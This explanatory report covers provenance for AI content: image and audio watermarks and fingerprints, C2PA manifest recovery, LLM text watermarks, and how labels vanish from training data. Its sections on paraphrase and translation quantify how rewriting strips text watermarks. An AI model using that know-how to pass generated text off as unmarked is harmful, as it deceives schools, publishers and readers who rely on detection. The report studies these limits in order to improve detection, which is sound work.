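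Training watermarks on more codecs helps, but not reliably. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that marks trained against Mimi or SNAC, two codecs that compress speech heavily, survived many codecs not used in training. But marks trained against Mimi failed on SNAC, and vice versa. An app may therefore unintentionally remove a voice clip's mark by adopting a new codec. Speed changes are also hard to withstand, according to *NeuMark* (2026), because they shift the timing that the detector depends on.

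### Fingerprints

A content fingerprint is computed from a file and leaves the file unchanged. pHash, a classic method, shrinks a picture, breaks it into coarse and fine patterns much as JPEG does, and keeps only the coarse ones. Each becomes a 1 if it is stronger than the median and a 0 if it is weaker, and these bits form the picture's code. Compression mostly alters fine detail, so a compressed copy's code differs from the original's by only a few bits. Newer fingerprints are long lists of numbers produced by neural networks, and similar pictures get similar lists.

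Kazempourradi and colleagues built a registry of about 99,000 product photographs and searched it with copies altered in 35 ways. PDQ, a pattern-based fingerprint from Meta, identified 49.5% of the copies, and DINOv2-B, a general-purpose network, identified 65.0%. Nearly all methods still worked on compressed or resized copies. On copies cropped to 70% of their width and height, PDQ never ranked the right picture first, while a smaller version of DINOv2 did so 91% of the time. Chromaprint, a sound fingerprint, found the source of every five-second extract from a 30-second track, but it almost always failed if someone raised the pitch by two semitones.

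A news agency can fingerprint pictures that it published 20 years ago. It can't put a watermark into the copies already in circulation.

### How a stripped file gets its record back

The C2PA standard uses both techniques to reconnect a file with its manifest. It calls them soft bindings, in contrast to the hard binding, the exact hash. With a watermark, the process that C2PA describes runs as follows:

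1. The creator's software puts a watermark containing an identifier into the picture, notes the identifier in the manifest, signs the manifest, and stores a copy in an online repository.
2. A platform strips the manifest from the file.
3. A reader's browser finds the watermark and extracts the identifier.
4. The browser asks the repository which manifests match. The reply can list none, one or several.
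5. The browser fetches the manifest and shows the picture's history.

With a fingerprint, the browser computes the code from the picture and sends the same query. In Adobe's working version of the watermark method, software reads the identifier from a TrustMark watermark and retrieves the matching manifest from Adobe's repository. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, calls the combination of manifest, watermark and fingerprint "Durable Content Credentials".

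The same method helps inside a company. C2PA gives the example of a media firm whose older editing tools drop manifests. The firm marks each incoming picture, stores the manifest internally, and restores it when the picture reaches the final tool, which is newer.

Embedding a watermark changes the pixels, so the creator has to do it before computing the hash. The creator should also compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark. When Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked their pictures, 62% no longer matched their earlier fingerprints under ISCC, an open international standard. Storing the fingerprint of the unmarked original cut ISCC's detection of altered copies from 47% to 19%.

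A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one that arrives with the file. Its hash describes the original bytes, which the reader doesn't have, so the reader learns only what the signer said about a picture that resembles this one. C2PA suggests also storing a fingerprint in the manifest, so that the browser can check whether the watermark has ended up on a different picture.

### Why searching needs a stricter threshold

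In the 64-bit example, the checker knew which message to expect and made one comparison. A reader who finds a stripped picture doesn't know which message to expect, so the repository has to compare the extracted bits with every identifier it holds. If each comparison has a false-match probability p and the repository holds N records, an unmarked picture gets N × p false matches on average. With ten million records and the rule of 50 matching bits, each unmarked picture would match 35 wrong histories on average.

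To keep the risk of a false match under 1% per picture, p, the chance that an unmarked picture matches any one mark, has to be at most one in a billion. For a 64-bit mark, that means requiring 56 matching bits instead of 50. The higher threshold lowers detection from 99.9% to 81% when compression flips 10% of the bits, and from 34% to 1% when editing flips 25%.

Error-correcting codes add spare bits that let the decoder repair mistakes. TrustMark uses them, and at default strength it recovered the exact identifier from every test picture after JPEG compression at quality 75. But its decoder repairs any reading close to a valid code, which amounts to comparing the picture with every possible identifier at once, so it reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked pictures, depending on the version. Checking the same readings against one expected message gave no false matches. A repository can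 get much of that benefit by discarding any identifier it never issued.

Short watermark messages give too few unique identifiers. AudioSeal's 16-bit message allows 65,536, and when Kazempourradi and colleagues assigned them at random to just 200 recordings, two recordings got the same one.

Fingerprints have the same problem, and adding spare bits can't fix it. The researchers set their image threshold at one false match per ten million comparisons. A registry of ten million pictures would need a rate of one in a billion, which they could not measure. Tightening the threshold only tenfold cut the smaller DINOv2 model's detection from 61% to 57%.

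Combining the two techniques recovers more files, as the researchers found when they applied both to the same altered copies:

| Medium | Watermark alone | Fingerprint alone | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Sound (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, TMK+PDQF) | 92% | 64% | 92% |

The copies included rotations and overlays that are harsher than an ordinary upload, so everyday recovery should be better. However, the video figure overstates recovery because the researchers compared each clip with its own expected message instead of searching for a match.

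### Near-identical pictures

Shops sell the same design on cases for ten phones, and the photographs are almost identical. When the researchers treated such photographs as separate items, they had to set the threshold so strictly that DINOv2-B's detection fell from 65% to 20%. That decision affected detection far more than the choice of fingerprint did.

The researchers tried comparing the details of the two pictures point by point after the search, but this did not raise detection, because near-copies match in their details too. A repository can instead group variants under one record, or return several candidates and let a person choose. Neither option works well for a news photograph, because the edited version and the original may look alike and the reader wants to know how they differ.

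### When a repository closes

C2PA's design lets a creator store a manifest in several repositories in case one shuts down, and a separate directory service records which repositories hold it. This protects creators who store more than one copy, but that service could also shut down.

Records can also disappear while the company is still in business. Gowal and colleagues expect services that store fingerprints to delete old ones, because storage costs money and false matches increase as the database grows. A mark that only indicates that a picture is AI-made avoids this problem because the picture itself carries the signal. SynthID's presence signal works this way, but it still needs a working detector, and Google must support every old version of the mark for as long as it wants to recognise pictures that carry it.

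### Detectors that only the maker can run

For more than a year, only selected testers could use Google's dedicated SynthID detection site, and everyone else had to use Gemini or OpenAI's website. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced on 7 October that the site was open to the public. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that it checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and that Apple's will follow.

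Public access to Google's SynthID Detector is a real improvement for a journalist with one suspicious picture. It does much less for a platform, because Google doesn't allow bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Gowal and colleagues had expected detectors to run far more often than embedders and to check most of what people share online. Checking at that scale requires a private arrangement with Google. Companies have a reason to keep detectors closed, since a watermark is much easier to remove for people who can study its detector.

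The C2PA list of approved methods had 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints in September 2026. If a picture has no metadata attached, a browser can't identify in advance which method the creator used, so it might have to try them all, including any whose owners don't publish a reader.

### Generators that add no mark

None of this helps with a picture whose generator never marked it. Someone who runs an open image model on their own computer can skip a marking step that comes after generation. Some developers try to prevent this by building the mark into the model. Stable Signature retrains the last part of an image generator so that every picture it makes carries the mark. This only works for models whose developers choose to do it.

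Fingerprints could identify unmarked pictures, but only if someone registers each one, and a person who avoids watermarks has no reason to do that. The public SynthID site covers four companies, so a picture from any other generator normally gets the same result as a photograph from a camera.

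## Watermarks in text

Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into an email copies only characters, with no file to hold a manifest. Any mark therefore has to be in the choice of words, which offers little room. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a 256 by 256 pixel image has more than 65,000 places to hide a signal. A chatbot's answer often has only a few hundred tokens.

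### How a favoured list marks a text

The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding token or tokens into a random number generator, which it uses to split the vocabulary in two. One part, a share γ of the vocabulary, is called the green list. The software adds a bonus to the score of every token on this list. A common bonus is 2, which multiplies a green-list token's odds against a token outside the list by e², or about 7.4.

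*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) explains that the watermark's bonus does little when the next token is almost certain, because it can hardly shift the choice. A short story therefore carries a stronger watermark than a list of capital cities.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the favoured list at each position and counts how many tokens came from it. For a text of T tokens with G favoured ones, the score is

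z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the average number of favoured tokens in an unmarked text, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. If tokens behave like independent coin flips, about one unmarked text in 32,000 scores above 4.

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) has about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A marked text with 140 favoured tokens has z = 40/7.07 = 5.7, well above a threshold of 4.

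### How SynthID-Text differs

Google uses a different method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities without adding a bonus. A likely token may be drawn more than once. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret function gives every remaining candidate a 0 or a 1, the higher value wins, and a coin flip settles ties. The final winner goes into the text.

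The detector recomputes these values for the finished text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores a little higher.

Because every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities, SynthID-Text can leave the overall distribution of the model's output unchanged. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, asked a language model to compare marked and unmarked texts. Its preferences were almost evenly split for SynthID-Text, but it preferred unmarked text to favoured-list text by a net 11 percentage points. However, SynthID-Text's secret functions depend on the preceding tokens, as the favoured list does, so it has the same weakness to rewriting.

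### What rewriting does to the score

Suppose another program edits the 200-token text and replaces half the tokens with unmarked ones. About 70 of the 100 surviving tokens are favoured, and about 50 of the 100 new tokens are favoured by chance. The total is then about 120, which is 20 more than expected in unmarked text, so z falls to 20/7.07 = 2.8, below the threshold.

A 400-token text rewritten in the same way would have about 240 favoured tokens on average, for a z of 4. About half of such texts would still fail the test, and reaching 5.7 again would take 800 tokens. In general, if a share s of the marked tokens survives, the text has to be 1/s² times as long to reach the same score.

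This calculation underestimates the loss because it assumes that every surviving token keeps its mark. If the favoured list depends on the h preceding tokens, a token reliably keeps its mark only when it and all h tokens before it survive. With half the tokens surviving at random positions, the share that keeps its mark is 0.5^(h+1), which is a quarter for h = 1 and a sixteenth for h = 3. For h = 3, the 200-token text has 102 or 103 favoured tokens, and z is about 0.35. Real rewriting usually leaves some phrases whole, so the loss falls between the two calculations.

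In one variant, a single token from the window determines each list. A changed token then scrambles about one later list instead of h, according to a footnote in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

Designers still use windows of several tokens because short ones are easier to reverse-engineer. With h = 0, the same words are favoured everywhere, so the mark resists editing very well, but an outsider who collects enough marked text can work out which words are favoured.

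Translating the text into German replaces nearly every token. The detector still sorts the German tokens into favoured and unfavoured, but the watermarked model did not choose them, so about half are favoured by chance and the z-score averages zero. Names and numbers may stay the same, but the tokens around them usually change.

In some languages, unmarked text can have a misleadingly high score. In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found that one token, a fragment of a character, made up 21.5% of their Tamil texts. If the favoured list never changed and included that token, an unmarked Tamil text of 200 tokens would have a z of about 3, and one of 400 tokens would cross the threshold.

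### Measurements after paraphrase

Researchers usually call edits that can remove a watermark attacks, and someone trying to remove a watermark can damage it more than someone tidying an email. But Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* that ordinary users may remove watermarks unintentionally when they translate and edit a chatbot's answer.

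Schäfer and colleagues generated marked texts of 200 tokens with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, then gave GPT-4o-mini an ordinary request to paraphrase them while keeping the meaning and tone. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unmarked English texts. The detectors for the favoured list and SynthID-Text each caught 99.9% of marked texts before paraphrasing, but 20% and 42% afterwards. When the thresholds allowed 5% false alarms, the detectors caught 39% and 61% of the paraphrased texts.

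The researchers paraphrased only the marked texts, so the false-alarm rate for paraphrased text could differ from 1%. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) avoids this problem by paraphrasing unmarked texts as well. It tested a watermark for models that route each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. After another model paraphrased the texts, the detector caught 34.9% of marked texts from one model and 57.0% from another, and it flagged at most 1.1% of the unmarked texts. These figures are close to Schäfer and colleagues' results for SynthID-Text, so paraphrasing probably removes about half of the detections when the threshold allows about 1% false alarms.

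Many studies report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Signature vs. Substance* (Guo, Smith and Uchendu, 2025) measured the AUC of four methods before and after a paraphrase by Llama 3 8B. The favoured-list method fell from 0.95 to 0.80, and the other three fell from at least 0.97 to between 0.64 and 0.87. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 can still miss most marked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is the kind of rate a school or publisher would want.

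Lighter edits weaken the watermark less. Han and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in 200-token SynthID-Text passages. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the detector still caught 98% of passages when the target was to replace 30% of the words, and 82% when the target was 70%. The 82% figure seems too high for a watermark that depends on neighbouring tokens. The true share of changed words was probably well below 70%, because the procedure stopped when it ran out of replaceable words and the model choosing the replacements could put the original word back.

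Quoting a watermarked passage in a longer document can hide the watermark, even if the passage's wording is unchanged. When Han and colleagues placed a watermarked passage among ten times as much human writing, the AUC of SynthID-Text dropped to 0.62 because the detector averaged over the whole document. A detector that looks for short watermarked stretches should do better.

### Measurements after translation

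After GPT-4o-mini translated Schäfer and colleagues' watermarked texts into German, the detector caught 2.7% of those marked with the favoured list and 2.3% of those marked with SynthID-Text. In French, it caught 1.9% and 2.5%. The threshold was set at 1% false alarms, so detection was little better than chance.

Mohamed and Gubri found somewhat more signal left. They translated 500 English texts into 17 languages with Google Translate, and the favoured-list detector caught between 7% (Bengali) and 29% (Dutch) of the translations at a 1% false alarm rate. Their version of the watermark used the gentler seeding rule and favoured a quarter of the vocabulary instead of half, which may explain part of the difference.

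Al Ghanim and colleagues compared watermarking methods in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. For a method whose favoured list depended on one preceding token, the AUC fell as low as 0.55, when Arabic was translated into English. A method with a four-token window lost its signal in every language pair, and the researchers suspect the window was the reason. The methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison supports the arithmetic above but does not prove it.

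People also translate text into another language and back, for example when a colleague abroad edits a draft. In Guo and colleagues' test, translating English text into French and back cut the favoured list's AUC to 0.52, lower than paraphrasing did. Han and colleagues ran the same kind of test on SynthID-Text with four languages. Chinese weakened the mark most, French and Italian much less, and Japanese least, so similarity to English can't be the whole explanation. They also found that poorer translation software weakened the mark more.

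### The 2023 result on long texts

Early evidence was more encouraging. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2024) reported experiments from 2023 in which people heavily rewrote watermarked texts. The detector could still find the watermark after reading 800 tokens on average, with a threshold of one false alarm in 100,000. This worked because rewriters tend to leave fragments of the original in place, and a long text contains enough of them for the watermark to be detected.

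*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested a watermark on texts that GPT-5 mini had paraphrased and on texts that another model had translated into Chinese and back. Both changes made the watermark harder to detect, though longer texts partly offset this.

The length of text needed to detect a watermark after rewriting seems to have grown since 2023. Schäfer and colleagues found that 20% of 200-token texts passed a 1% threshold for the favoured list, which implies an average z of about 1.5. At that rate, reaching Kirchenbauer and colleagues' stricter threshold of 4.3 would take roughly 1,650 tokens, about twice the 800 reported in 2023. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different texts, settings and rewriters. Even 800 tokens is about 600 words, longer than most emails, reviews and social media posts. Extra length helps very little after a one-way translation,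 because few fragments are left to add up.

### Marks keyed to meaning

One response is to choose the favoured tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text. A method called SIR uses a second model to turn that text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It computes the bonuses from the embedding, so "she left quickly" and "she hurried away" lead to similar bonuses for the next token.

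SIR tolerates changes to the preceding text, but if the rewriter swaps the marked word itself for a synonym, the synonym may have a completely different bonus. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He et al., 2024) addresses this with X-SIR, which groups words that have the same meaning across languages, such as "house", "maison" and "casa", and gives every word in a group the same bonus.

The dual-embedding watermark (DEW) of Schäfer and colleagues goes further by computing one embedding for the context and another for each candidate token. It scrambles both with secret random matrices and then measures the angle θ between them. The token's bonus is

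bonus = λ × tanh(c√n × cos θ)

where n is the length of the scrambled lists, c is a constant, and λ is the largest bonus allowed. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A synonym has a similar embedding, so it gets a similar bonus, and the mark fades gradually as the meaning drifts. The detector adds up the bonuses of the tokens in the text and needs no access to the model.

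The table shows Schäfer and colleagues' detection rates at the 1% threshold, with the stronger of their two DEW settings. Generating an unmarked text took 3.8 seconds.

| Method | Unedited | Paraphrased | Into German | Into French | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured list | 99.9% | 20% | 3% | 2% | 3.8 |
| SIR | 97% | 63% | 21% | 18% | 7.2 |
| X-SIR | 92% | 59% | 29% | 21% | 6.0 |
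| DEW | 99.9% | 54% | 52% | 30% | 4.8 |

DEW looks like a large advance in surviving translation, but its German figures need correcting. Its thresholds came from unmarked English text, and Schäfer and colleagues warn that they may give a different false-alarm rate in German. Their results imply that they do. At the looser threshold, meant to give 5% false alarms, DEW caught 90.4% of the German translations, but its AUC for German was 0.756. If f is the true false-alarm rate, the AUC must be at least (1 − f) × 0.904, so f is at least 16%, over three times the intended rate. DEW's German detection at a true false-alarm rate of 1% is therefore probably well below 52%.

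DEW's success also depends on the model. With the embedding tables of Gemma 7B and Falcon 7B, the weaker DEW setting caught only 4% and 6% of German translations at the 1% threshold. Using Llama's table instead raised these figures to 51% and 48%. There is also a trade-off between detecting paraphrases and detecting translations. Removing the token's meaning from the calculation raised detection after paraphrase from 35% to 57%, but lowered it after German translation from 44% to 4%.

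Watermarks keyed to meaning also slow generation and lower text quality. DEW makes generation about 27% slower. In quality comparisons judged by a language model, unmarked text beat DEW text by a net 11 points, the same margin as over favoured-list text, and beat SIR text by 26. Another method, k-SemStamp, regenerates each sentence until its meaning falls in an allowed region. It took 57 seconds per text, and its detector caught only 24% of texts after paraphrasing.

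Results for these methods disagree across studies. SIR was among the best after paraphrasing in Schäfer and colleagues' test, but the worst of four in Guo and colleagues'. X-SIR did far better than the favoured list on German translations in the table above, but caught fewer translated texts than the list in all 17 languages in Mohamed and Gubri's test. They attribute this weakness to X-SIR's vocabulary groups, which contain whole words, whereas models break most words in less common languages into fragments. For example, only 0.13% of Hebrew dictionary words are single tokens, so most Hebrew text falls outside every group.

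### Translating back before checking

Mohamed and Gubri's own method, STEAM, leaves the watermark alone and changes the detector. If someone has translated a marked English text into Bengali, a translation back into English may restore many of the original words in their original order. The detector doesn't know the original language, so it searches:

1. It translates the suspect text into three randomly chosen languages and computes z for each version.
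2. It uses the grammar and sounds of those languages to predict which untried language would give a higher z, and tries that one.
3. It stops after 20 of the 133 available languages and keeps the highest z.

The method also replaces γ with the share of favoured tokens in 500 human-written texts in each language, which corrects for cases like the Tamil one.

After texts were translated into the 17 test languages, STEAM's AUC was between 0.967 and 0.982, and it detected 46% to 66% of marked texts at a 1% false alarm rate. Its AUC was on average 0.23 higher than that of the two watermarks that group words by meaning, and about 0.28 higher than that of the plain favoured list.

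These results are hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that translating text into French and back left the favoured list at 0.52, since STEAM relies on the same kind of round trip. The two studies used different models, watermark settings and translators. The translator alone may not explain the gap, because Mohamed and Gubri tried nine combinations of translation services and the AUC never fell below 0.94.

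STEAM's results by text length are also odd. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught about 80% of the shortest third of texts but only 33% of the longest third, although the z formula predicts that longer texts are easier to detect. One possible cause is a small error in the assumed share of favoured tokens. The resulting error in the expected count grows in proportion to text length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length. Long unmarked texts could therefore score too high and raise the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1%.

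Translating the text through a second language also weakened detection, lowering the average AUC to 0.884 and the detection rate to between 16% and 40%. STEAM does not address paraphrasing.

Whoever checks the text pays the entire cost. Twenty translations cost nothing with Google Translate, 6 cents with a DeepSeek model and 22 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These amounts are trivial for a journalist with one document, but a platform that checked a million posts a day would pay $60,000 a day at the DeepSeek price.

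### Searchable logs of outputs

A provider can also keep a record of everything its model writes and compare suspect texts with that record, much like matching a picture by its fingerprint. Schäfer and colleagues describe WaterPool, a 2025 system that combines a log with a watermark. It stores an embedding of each output with the private key used to watermark it. To check a text, the software finds the stored embedding closest in meaning, retrieves its key, and runs the ordinary detector with that key.

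This approach is promising because a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning. *WoE Wrote It?* measured similarity of meaning on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones 0. Paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two answers by the same model to the same prompt scored only 0.13. A search could often distinguish a paraphrased answer from a new answer to the same prompt. Matching translations would require embeddings that work across languages.

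The number of false matches grows with the size of the log, as it does in a registry of pictures. Short answers are the hardest to match correctly, since thousands of people may receive nearly the same three sentences about how long to boil an egg, and some people would write those sentences themselves.

Logs also create a privacy problem that watermarks don't. The provider has to keep a searchable record of what its model wrote for every user, including answers about illnesses, debts and divorces. Storing only embeddings reduces the exposure, but the record still shows roughly what each answer was about. If the provider honours a user's request to delete a conversation, it has to delete the matching entry too, and the text can no longer be traced through the log.

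## Labels on training data

Developers train language models on text from billions of web pages, and most of the labels on those pages disappear before training starts. Suppose a museum publishes a racist pamphlet from the 1930s for historians to study. The web page includes the curator's name and a copyright line in the footer. The museum uses a tag in the page's code to ask AI companies not to train on it, and a box at the top to warn readers that the pamphlet is propaganda and its claims are false.

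### From web page to tokens

A crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, saves the page's HTML code and its headers, which are short fields the server sends with the page. This saved copy still contains all the museum's labels.

Text extraction does the most damage to labels. The extraction program keeps the part of the page with the most running prose and discards menus, adverts and footers. This removes the copyright line in the footer and the opt-out tag in the page's code. It may also remove the warning box, since its code can look like an advert's. The pamphlet stays because it is the longest stretch of prose on the page.

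The news site The Intercept described two such programs in its 2024 complaint against OpenAI. One, Dragnet, extracts the main article and cannot capture the author or title. The other, Newspaper, can capture both, but The Intercept alleges that OpenAI chose not to capture them, to keep Newspaper's output consistent with Dragnet's.

Filtering removes labels that remain after extraction. Google's C4, an influential dataset built from a 2019 crawl, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, a rule that deletes most author and copyright lines. Its builders also deleted lines containing "terms of use" and removed Wikipedia's "citation needed" markers, which flag unsourced claims. These rules served their purpose of making the text cleaner.

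Deduplication removes repeated text. C4 kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once, so if the museum put the same three-sentence warning on 400 pages, 399 of them would lose it. Other methods delete all but one of a group of nearly identical pages. If nine other sites have reposted the pamphlet without its labels and the software keeps one copy at random, the museum's labeled version has a one in ten chance of being kept.

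Developers then combine many datasets, usually converting them to a common format. Fields that only some of the datasets have, such as author or licence, are easy to leave out. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, point out that datasets often contain other datasets, and that one model's output can end up in the next model's training data.

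Finally, tokenization turns the text into a long sequence of numbers, which software cuts into pieces of equal length. If the pamphlet is 10,000 tokens long and each piece holds 2,048, a warning that had survived at the top would appear only in the first of five pieces, and the model could train on the other four without it.

### Missing and wrong dataset licences

A dataset's licence can restrict risky uses, for instance by limiting a collection of hate speech to research. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. It found that licences on popular hosting sites were missing at rates above 70% and wrong at rates above 50%. The group used the term "license laundering" for cases where a hosted copy's label allowed more uses than the dataset's creators intended.

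*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 1,015 Hugging Face datasets with a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause) included the licence itself. All three licences require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets contained the full licence text, and 2.3% had both the text and the notice. By comparison, studies cited in the paper found incomplete licences in 7% to 15% of packages in three large software registries.

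The two audits measure different things, so they can't show whether labelling has improved since 2023. A dataset can have the right label and no licence file, and its creator may well be happy for people to use it. But a user who receives no notice has none to pass on. Even when a dataset does have a notice, Jewitt and colleagues found that it seldom reaches the models and applications built on that dataset.

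Users often can't find the dataset named on a model's page. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from model pages and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on Hugging Face. Many names were incomplete, for example because they left out the organisation that published the data.

### Why an opt-out does not follow a copy

The best-known opt-out is robots.txt, a file at the top level of a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which paths. One file can cover a million pages, and the owner can change it in a minute. But its rules apply only to addresses on that site, so if someone reposts a museum's page on a forum, a crawler that visits the forum checks the forum's robots.txt instead of the museum's.

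The rule also applies only when a crawler visits. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 web domains and found that restrictions added within one year covered about 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Those restrictions don't affect copies of C4 that people had already downloaded.

A rule embedded in a file stays with it, as a watermark does, but the owner has to add the rule to every file and can't change it later.

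| Label | Where it is | After someone reposts the page | After text extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule | Separate file on the site | Lost | Lost |
| Opt-out in a header | Sent with the page | Lost | Lost |
| Opt-out tag | In the page's code | Kept if they copy the code | Lost |
| Author or copyright line | In the visible page | Kept if they copy the line | Usually lost |
| Canary string | In the text of a file | Kept if they copy the whole file | Kept if it is beside the extracted text |

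The developer could close much of this gap by storing each document's address and checking the current rule before every training run, but this would still miss the reposted copies.

### Standards for AI preferences in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group almost two years ago on how sites can state preferences about AI use of their content. One of the group's two drafts defines a vocabulary for the preferences, and the other defines where a site puts them. The IETF slides *Aipref Draft Status* (2025) give the example "Content-Usage: ai=n", which a site could send as a header or write in robots.txt. They also list as an open question whether a preference should apply when a company collects the data or when it uses them.

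Progress has been slow. An earlier attempt to finish the drafts failed to reach consensus, and the chairs then asked for a minimal version, according to an IETF meeting summary. By March 2026, the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to the minutes of another IETF meeting. Yet the August draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. Lumar, a company that scans websites, found on 5 October that both drafts were moving again but that nobody had deployed them beyond the authors' own demonstrations, according to its tracking page, *AIPREF Content-Usage*.

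Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI then announced support in late October for a simpler proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the existing grammar of robots.txt. Normally a site names a crawler and lists the paths it may not fetch. Under the proposal, the site can name a purpose, such as AI training, and one entry then covers every company that takes part.

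This is an improvement for site owners, who until now had to keep a separate rule for each company's crawler. But the rule still applies to an address, so it doesn't cover copies hosted elsewhere. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says OpenAI will implement it "in the coming months".

Microsoft has treated two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as a refusal of AI training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that this will end on 1 March 2027 for sites that don't switch to the shared opt-out. Site owners who miss the news will lose their opt-out even though their tags are still in place.

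Ignoring robots.txt does not necessarily break the law. In December 2025, a New York federal judge ruled in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI that crawling a site against its robots.txt does not violate the US ban on circumventing technical protections.

### Canary strings

Benchmarks are test sets for comparing models. If a model has already trained on the questions and answers, its score overstates its ability. Some benchmark authors therefore put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, each with a random identifier.

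Before training, a developer can delete every document that contains the string. After training, an auditor can test whether the model finds the string more likely than random strings of the same form. The usual measure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

where rank 1 is the string that the model finds most likely. A canary that ranks first among 2²⁰ candidates (about a million) has an exposure of 20, and the model almost certainly trained on it. If the model never saw the string, the rank is random, and half the time the exposure is below 1.

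Both checks fail when the questions appear without the string. Someone who quotes three questions in a blog post has no reason to paste the string as well. Text extraction can drop the string if it is in a comment or header, and when software splits a file into passages, only one passage contains it. The model can then learn the questions while the string's exposure stays near zero.

There is little direct evidence for each route, because a stripped copy looks like any other text. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had entered GPT-4's training data by mistake. Every BIG-bench task had the canary string, so either the copies had lost it or nobody filtered for it.

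Developers can find benchmark questions in training data by searching for the questions themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search of a language model's training data for runs of eight words or tokens shared with benchmark items, which led the developers to remove 88,625 documents. According to the report, benchmark items get into the data through web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions. Items can enter by any of these routes without the canary.

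About 87% of the 197,149 matches were near-exact copies, partly because the search looks for shared runs of eight words and so tends to miss reworded text. A 30-word question contains 23 such runs. If a rewriter keeps each word with probability 0.8, about four runs survive on average (23 × 0.8⁸), and the search usually finds the question. If the rewriter keeps only half the words, the average falls to 0.09, and the search nearly always misses it. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased and translated items.

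*FLUX* (2026), which describes another training dataset, searched the raw documents for benchmark contamination before any parsing or filtering. Searches for canaries should also come first, since later steps may delete the string. *FLUX* found only 243 contaminated documents among about 62 million and calls the rate negligible. However, the share of questions affected is a more useful measure for the benchmark. The contaminated documents affected 322 items from MMLU, a general knowledge test with roughly 14,000 test questions, or about 2%.

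Contamination makes a model look safer on a safety test than it is. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 harmful requests were in the training data, each with a model refusal attached. A model that refuses all 100 and 70% of the other 400 scores 76%, but its refusal rate on new requests is 70%.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) shows how hard this is to prevent, even for people who try. It describes a model that screens messages for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) and similar attacks. The developers first searched for runs of four characters shared between the training texts and their test sets. This removed 92% to 96% of the candidates, so they switched to runs of three words. But they checked only their own four test sets, which left out the tests behind half of the ten scores in one results table and all the external benchmarks in another. They measured the overlap after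 training for every set but one.

### Lawsuits over removed copyright information

US law forbids some removal of labels. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it unlawful to intentionally remove copyright management information, such as an author's name, a title or licence terms. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes the provision as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy that information with it. However, the person removing the information must also know, or have reason to know, that the removal will help or hide an infringement. These requirements complicate a claim about routine processing, because an engineer who runs an extraction program to get cleaner text can say that the lost names were a side effect.

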